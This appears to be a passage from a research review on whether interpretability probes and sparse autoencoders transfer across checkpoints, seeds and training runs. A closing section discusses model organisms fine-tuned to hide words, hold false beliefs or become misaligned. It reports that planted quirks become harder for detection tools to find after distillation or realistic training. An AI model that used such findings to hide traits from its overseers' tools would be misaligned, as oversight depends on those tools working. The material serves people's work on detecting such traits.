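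*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, tests SAEs trained on the base model on 1,024 responses from the 9-billion-parameter chat model. They raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds some new ones for chat. The new features matter little for predicting the next token, so an SAE can miss them without raising the loss much.

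Missing features are a problem if they are the ones someone wants to monitor. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs with SAEs that had further training on chat data. The two gave similar losses on a Gemma chat model. But the chat SAE's reconstruction of the direction associated with refusing requests had a cosine of 0.98 with the original (an angle of about 11°), while the base SAE's had a cosine of only 0.86 (about 31°).

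A feature can also change its meaning while the SAE keeps working. According to Tsatsos's summary, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on base models reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models 7 to 8% less accurately than those of the base models. The features were still relevant but fired in different patterns, so a label written for a feature in the base model may no longer describe when it fires in the chat model.

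In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using ordinary pretraining documents. They then applied it to chat conversations in post-trained versions of the model. Both the model and the kind of text had changed, so either could explain why a feature behaves differently. Running the base model on the same conversations would separate the two effects.

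Using one SAE for all versions avoids matching features between them, but its dictionary can't contain features that only post-training introduced. For some properties this may not matter. Laubrock cites Heidari and colleagues (2026), who used one model's published checkpoints to track its representation of whether it is being evaluated. The representation was already present in the base model, and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it.

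### How to tell that a tool has gone stale

A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint can stop working on a later one without any sign of this in its output. Tsatsos found that the angle between the old and new directions is a weak guide to whether a probe still works, and an SAE's loss can look fine even when one important direction has degraded. The reliable way to check is to keep a set of labeled examples, run the frozen probe or SAE on them after each update, and compare its results with those of a refitted one.

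| Result on the new checkpoint | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen probe ranks examples well but flags too many or too few | The scores have shifted | Choose a new threshold |
| The frozen probe ranks poorly and a refitted one ranks well | The direction has moved | Realign or retrain the probe |
| Both rank poorly | The information is weaker, or no longer linear, at that place | Try other layers and positions |
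| A classifier that sees only the text does as well as the probe | The probe may be reading the wording | Don't treat its stability as evidence about the model |

The last row matters because a probe that works by detecting keywords could keep working after every update. On XSTest, Tsatsos's text classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, well below the probes' scores. On the OR-Bench prompts, the classifier's AUROC was 0.64, and the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.67.

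Duan's stale probes mostly belonged in the second row. In 42 cases, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a matrix that translates the new activity back into the old form, and gave the translated activity to the frozen probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, the probe regained half of the loss or returned to an AUROC above 0.70, which was the standard for success. That standard is lenient, but the probes for personal information far exceeded it, returning to 0.85–0.86, about where they had started. Matching each prompt's new activity with the old activity for a different prompt made the probes worse, so the translation depended on real correspondences between the two models.

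Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. When there are too many probes to check, a predictor can identify some likely failures from the probe, the layer and the planned update. For kinds of update not used to build the predictor, its ranking of the expected losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past cases.

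The labeled examples also have to resemble the text the tool will be used on. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, Laubrock's authorship probes trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages backward, with a typical *d*′ of about −0.5, even though the checkpoint had not changed. Testing the probes on newspaper articles would not have revealed this problem.

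## Short runs and fine-tuned stand-ins as substitutes for the full model

Most of the comparisons so far were between checkpoints of the same training run. Anyone who lacks the checkpoints, or wants to change the training, has to train a cheaper model instead. Such a replica differs from an early checkpoint of the full model. It may have completed its learning-rate schedule, and it usually has a different seed and less training data. Its developers may also have taken a shortcut, such as fine-tuning a behavior into a finished model when a real model would acquire it over long training.

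Not all of these differences make the replica worse. A separate run one-tenth as long as the full one can end with settled weights, whereas a checkpoint 10% of the way through the full run has weights that haven't settled. The checkpoint does have the same heads as the final model, while the shorter run's heads don't match them one for one.

### Annealing

The learning rate for the Pythia models falls along a cosine curve that spans the whole run. The planned length affects the learning rate at every step after the warmup, so a checkpoint 10% of the way through differs from the end of a run one-tenth as long, even with the same seed and data. A warmup-stable-decay schedule makes checkpoints and short runs easier to compare. The learning rate rises briefly, stays at its peak for most of the run, and falls to zero at the end. Short and long runs can be identical until the short run's learning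 rate starts to fall, so a developer can produce a finished short run by copying any checkpoint from the stable phase and training the copy while lowering its learning rate to zero.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and lengths this way, with the decay taking up the last 20% of each run. Their models have an extra module just before the readout that splits the activity into three parts:

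activity = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts are 33,732 topics with readable labels, which the model learns to detect from labeled text. There are three times as many unknown concepts, which the model finds during training. Because the readout is linear, every token's score splits into the same three parts, and a researcher can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction.

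The independence loss measures how much the known and unknown parts overlap. When they do, some of what is attributed to a labeled concept may belong to an unlabeled one. In the team's diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, this loss was between 30 and 80 before annealing and between 5 and 20 afterward, a 3- to 10-fold improvement. Training compute accounted for 14% of the variation in the loss between models before annealing and about 80% after it, so the unannealed checkpoints alone would barely have shown that larger runs do better. Three other measures, including how accurately the module detects the known concepts, barely changed.

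The falling learning rate may not have caused the improvement. Before the decay, the model received the correct known concepts in place of its own predictions about half of the time, and this share fell to zero during the decay. The developers also limited the model to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time. Madsen and colleagues consider these changes the likely reason for the improvement, and the annealed models had also trained on more text. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling, is another reason for doubt, because its independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, after other settings had shifted, while its learning rate stayed at the peak.

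Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, made a cleaner comparison, though of a much simpler property. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, and in one set of runs they changed only the final learning rate, to 0, 1% or 10% of the peak. They then computed the effective rank of the readout, roughly the number of directions it makes real use of. (The formula is the one Xu used for the participation ratio of a head's output.)

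The rank was about the same whether the learning rate ended at 0 or at 1%, but ending at 10% left the rank higher and the loss worse. So, for rank, a model whose learning rate has nearly reached zero is a fair substitute for one that finished its schedule. The experiment does not show whether this also holds for heads, circuits or features.

A replica can match the full model's loss and still differ internally. In the same set of models, the 28-million-parameter ones with nearly equal loss had effective ranks ranging from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Smaller batches and weaker weight decay each lowered the effective rank without consistently affecting the loss.

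The learning rate may also explain some of the late stability in Pythia. *PolyPythias* trained probes for seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech and sentiment, and measured how far the probes' directions rotated between successive checkpoints. The rotation peaked around step 2,000, when the warmup ends, then declined to about 20° by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. If representations settle because each step changes the weights less, a model on a warmup-stable-decay schedule might not settle until its final decay.

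Developers often change the data for the annealing stage too, as Ai2 did for OLMo-7B. Comparing a model before and after that stage then can't separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

### Other seeds

Each run in *PolyPythias* uses the same code, settings and text collection as the original model of its size, but starts from different weights and groups the text into different batches. Average results varied little between seeds. Accuracy and the performance of probes for linguistic properties each improved at similar times across seeds. The curves of probe accuracy over training also had nearly the same shape at all five model sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99.

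The models' individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement between two models on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ between seeds was about 0.7 at step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The higher agreement at step 1,000 is misleading because the models were still poor at the tasks. The team suspects they all began with the same wrong default answers. Someone comparing several very short runs could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the runs had converged on one solution.

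The same measure allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of substitute. At step 10,000, or 7% of training, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers at a κ of about 0.5, which is about how well two fully trained models with different seeds agreed with each other. Later checkpoints matched the final model's answers more closely than a fully trained model with a different seed did.

Bad runs are hard to identify early. In the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes, weight statistics such as overall size and variance did depart from the usual pattern long before the scores fell. But predicting final performance reliably required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which would save a developer very little training time.

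For interpretability, the important question is what it would mean for two seeds to have "the same" mechanism. Sean Trott proposes five criteria in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*:

| Criterion | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job in each. |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training. |
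| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth. |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head. |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region among the possible weights or activations. |

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary. The others describe how extensive the resemblance is, and a claim can hold on some but not all of them.

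To try out the developmental and positional criteria, Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models read ten English stories. Each head's score was the average share of its attention that went to the token just before:

score = [1 / (*n* − 1)] × Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention from position *i* to the previous position and *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more strongly. The location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

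The 95% agreement in timing is easier to reach than it sounds, because any two curves that start low, rise near step 1,000 and then level off will be highly correlated. Each model's score also comes from whichever head is strongest at that step, so one head could replace another without changing the curve. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test whether the model uses them.

*Start Making Sense(s)* found a similar split for a skill that the model does use, telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Across seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia, this ability followed nearly the same course during training, but the layer with the most important heads varied markedly. The paper describes the seeds as trained on the same sequence of tokens. According to *PolyPythias*, however, the documents were reshuffled and packed differently for each seed, so the starting weights may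 not be the only cause of the variation.

Seeds can also differ in whether the leading head changes later in training, as it did for subject-verb agreement in six of ten runs. A replica with another seed can therefore show what kind of head to look for and when it is likely to appear, but researchers still have to search for the head itself in the full model.

Automated methods could make that search easy, and one objection to Trott's project is that researchers could then analyze every model separately. Trott replies that to make sense of all the results, they would still need some account of what makes two models alike.

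### A small dataset used many times

A cheap run can save data in two ways, by stopping early or by repeating a small dataset. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied the second in a toy model simple enough to draw. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, or features, of which about ten are active. The model compresses the input to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

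compressed: *h* = *Wx*

rebuilt: *x′* = max(0, *Wᵀh* + *b*)

The model has only two numbers with which to represent 10,000 features, so it can't represent them all. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps, each on the entire training set, and varied only the number of examples in that set.

With few training examples, the model stored the examples. Plotted in two dimensions, they lay at the corners of a regular polygon, one per corner, while the features were scattered. With many examples, the examples were scattered and five features formed a pentagon. The model mostly did not represent the other 9,995 features. Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a neat pattern, and the loss on new data rose before it fell as the number of examples grew.

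The small-data model has its own orderly structure, but an interpretability researcher who looked for features in it would find a mess. Its feature directions would also be useless for understanding a model trained on more data.

Adam Jermyn, an outside researcher who replicated the result, found that changing the weight decay did not move the switch. It depended instead on how often each feature occurred in the training set, and came at roughly ten occurrences. Since each feature is active in one example out of 1,000, this corresponds to about 10,000 examples. That figure is approximate, because the general solution began at 5,000 examples in the original experiments and at 20,000 in Jermyn's first replication. The rule was less exact in models that compressed the input to more than two numbers.

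Repeating just part of the data also had an effect. In a set of 30,000 examples, one example that appeared five times replaced one of the five features. Some models trained on an intermediate amount of data briefly learned general features but lost them by the end of training, so a correct analysis of an early checkpoint would not have held for the finished model.

Henighan and colleagues say it is an open question whether the toy result applies to real models. It doesn't apply directly to a short run on fresh text, where the model sees most passages once and has little chance to store them. Nanda and colleagues found the same contrast between repeated and fresh data in their addition experiments. If the toy result extends to language models, a short run on varied text should produce a safer substitute for the full model than a long run on a small collection of text, though the substitute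 may still lack features that occur only a few times in its data.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The widely used Chinchilla rule puts the compute-optimal balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. Cheap runs often stop near that point, but developers train many released models much longer because a smaller model costs less to run. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the rule gives 8.2 billion tokens, or about 4,000 steps. The full run is about 37 times as long. *PolyPythias* found that benchmark scores kept improving well past the compute-optimal point.

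The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues tracked was still shrinking long after step 4,000 in most runs, so a compute-optimal replica might have a much larger circuit than the full model. But a proper replica would also have annealed its weights by that step, and nobody has tested whether annealing alone would shrink the circuit.

Very long training can make small models more fragile. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights damages late checkpoints of OLMo 1B more than early ones. Fine-tuning also harms late checkpoints more when every checkpoint uses the same learning rate, and tuning the rate for each checkpoint removes the problem on some tasks but not others. So a fine-tuning experiment on an early checkpoint could underestimate how much fine-tuning would harm the final model. Similarly, Kulkarni and colleagues found that their 4-million-parameter model was worse after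 quantization if it had trained on 128 billion tokens than if it had trained on fewer.

Some late changes may be specific to one model family. The smallest Pythia models get worse toward the end of pretraining. In the 14-million-parameter model, this decline coincides with a sharp fall in the effective rank of the readout, which earlier researchers took to be the cause. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except that attention and the MLP run in sequence rather than in parallel. It neither got worse nor lost rank. Another version, trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, had a very low rank and still didn't get worse. The late collapse that Stecher and colleagues found in the last layer of a larger Pythia might also be specific to that family, so it would be worth checking another family before treating the collapse as a normal result of long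 training.

The same study directly compares training lengths from 8 to 128 billion tokens. The longer runs had lower loss and higher effective rank. But all the runs had the same number of steps, so the longer ones used larger batches, which raise effective rank on their own.

Small runs can still be good for forecasting averages. Madsen and colleagues fitted trends to their small models and extrapolated them to Steerling, which used about 250 times as much compute as their largest small runs. They predicted that concepts would account for 91.5% of the strength of Steerling's token scores, and the actual figure was 87.6%. They predicted a rating of 3.87 out of 5 for how well concepts matched their labels, and the actual rating was 3.77. Their forecast for the independence loss was less accurate, at 2.16 compared with an actual value of 1.55. A second formula, with separate terms for model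 size and number of tokens, fitted the small models better but did worse on Steerling, predicting a loss of 0.62.

The second formula suggests that a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly would be misleading in different ways. The independence loss and the detection of known concepts improved mainly with model size, while the match between concepts and labels improved mainly with the amount of text. These measures are averages over thousands of concepts in models designed to be interpretable, and a good forecast of an average gives little information about any one concept.

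### Fine-tuned stand-ins for unwanted behavior

To test whether their tools can detect deception or a hidden goal, researchers need a model known to have that trait. They usually make one, called a model organism, by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of the behavior. This takes hours instead of months, and because the researchers know what they trained into the model, they can check whether a tool's result is correct.

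Fine-tuning a stand-in on a narrow task leaves its own traces in the model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Six became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, money or sports. Six were trained to play a game in which they had to hide a word, and one developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

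The researchers ran each organism and its parent model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They took the activity at the first five tokens in the middle layer and averaged the difference:

δ = average of (activity in the organism − activity in the parent)

These texts had nothing to do with the planted behavior, but δ still contained information about it. When the researchers translated δ into tokens, the cat lover's list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added δ to the organism's activity while it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the result was a joke about cat coffee.

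An AI agent with access to this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the organism's activity along δ with the parent's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the trace is overfitting. In the third, they got slightly worse, but replacing activity along unrelated directions also made them worse.

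Model organisms can make interpretability tools look better than they are, because a tool may get the right answer by detecting recent training on many documents about one subject, such as cakes. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training on varied data would have no such trace, so the tool might find nothing. Consistent with this, general chat training left little or no readable trace in the same tests.

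One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the trace, and with equal amounts the agent usually failed. With mixed data, though, one of the three models also learned the false facts less firmly, so part of its improvement in realism came from a weaker behavior.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for the strength of the behavior. They trained 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of a reference version.

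They used seven training methods. In the first three, they fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, synthetic documents that mention the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers. The next three added an equal amount of unrelated data to each of these. In the seventh, which they consider more realistic, they repeated a stage of OLMo's own post-training with the quirk worked into part of the original data.

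The researchers then tried four tools on the organisms. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The others either added the activity difference to the model, which is called steering, or translated it into tokens. Results varied widely between organisms that behaved almost identically, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Most consistently, quirks from the realistic method were among the hardest to find. That method scored lowest or second lowest for almost every quirk with the oracles and with steering.

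In eight comparisons on OLMo with the oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made no real difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier result. The control for behavior may partly explain why, since a mixture that weakens a quirk also tends to hide it. It can't be the full explanation, because in two of the three models Minder and colleagues tested, the trace faded much more than the false beliefs did.

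Distillation much more consistently made quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues used organisms as teachers and trained a clean model of the other type on their answers. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in the trained organisms themselves. A likely explanation is that the original fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that leaves a trace, while a student's training data contain the quirk only within its teacher's ordinary answers.

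The comparison between realistic and ordinary training is imperfect because the two did not always use data from the same source. The researchers made the realistic data for the Italian food quirk by rewriting existing answers, and for the submarine quirk by adding outside examples. The source matters, because the submarine quirk became harder to find when they replaced its data with synthetic data, even though the organisms showed the quirk just as often. They also repeated the cake training with the data in three different orders and got similar scores, which suggests that chance plays a small role. But the tools did poorly on that quirk in the first place, so the scores had little room to vary.

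Model organisms are still useful. A planted behavior gives researchers a known answer to check a tool against, and neither of these studies would have been possible without one. Easy organisms can also rule out bad tools, since a tool that fails on one is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about organisms with more realistic training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on organisms made in many ways, including distilled ones, and matching how strongly they show the behavior. Success on organisms made in only one way is weak evidence that a tool will work on a model whose problem nobody planted.

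### Which differences researchers have isolated

| Difference | Closest matched comparison | What is still mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Final learning rate | Kulkarni and colleagues changed it alone | Nothing, but they measured only loss and geometry |
| The whole annealing stage | Madsen and colleagues tested models before and after | Learning rate, extra training and concept settings |
| Seed | *PolyPythias* kept the model design and text collection the same | Starting weights and data order |
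| Number of distinct examples | Henighan and colleagues changed it alone | Nothing, but only in a toy model |
| Length of training | Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps the same | Amount of text and batch size |
| Method of planting a behavior | Szablewski and colleagues matched the behavior's strength | Training method and, in some cases, data source |

A researcher could isolate the effect of annealing on circuits and features with fairly little compute. They could copy a checkpoint from the stable phase of a run, anneal one copy, and train the other on the same text at the peak learning rate. Any difference between the two copies' circuits or features beyond the interpretability method's noise would then come from the learning rate.
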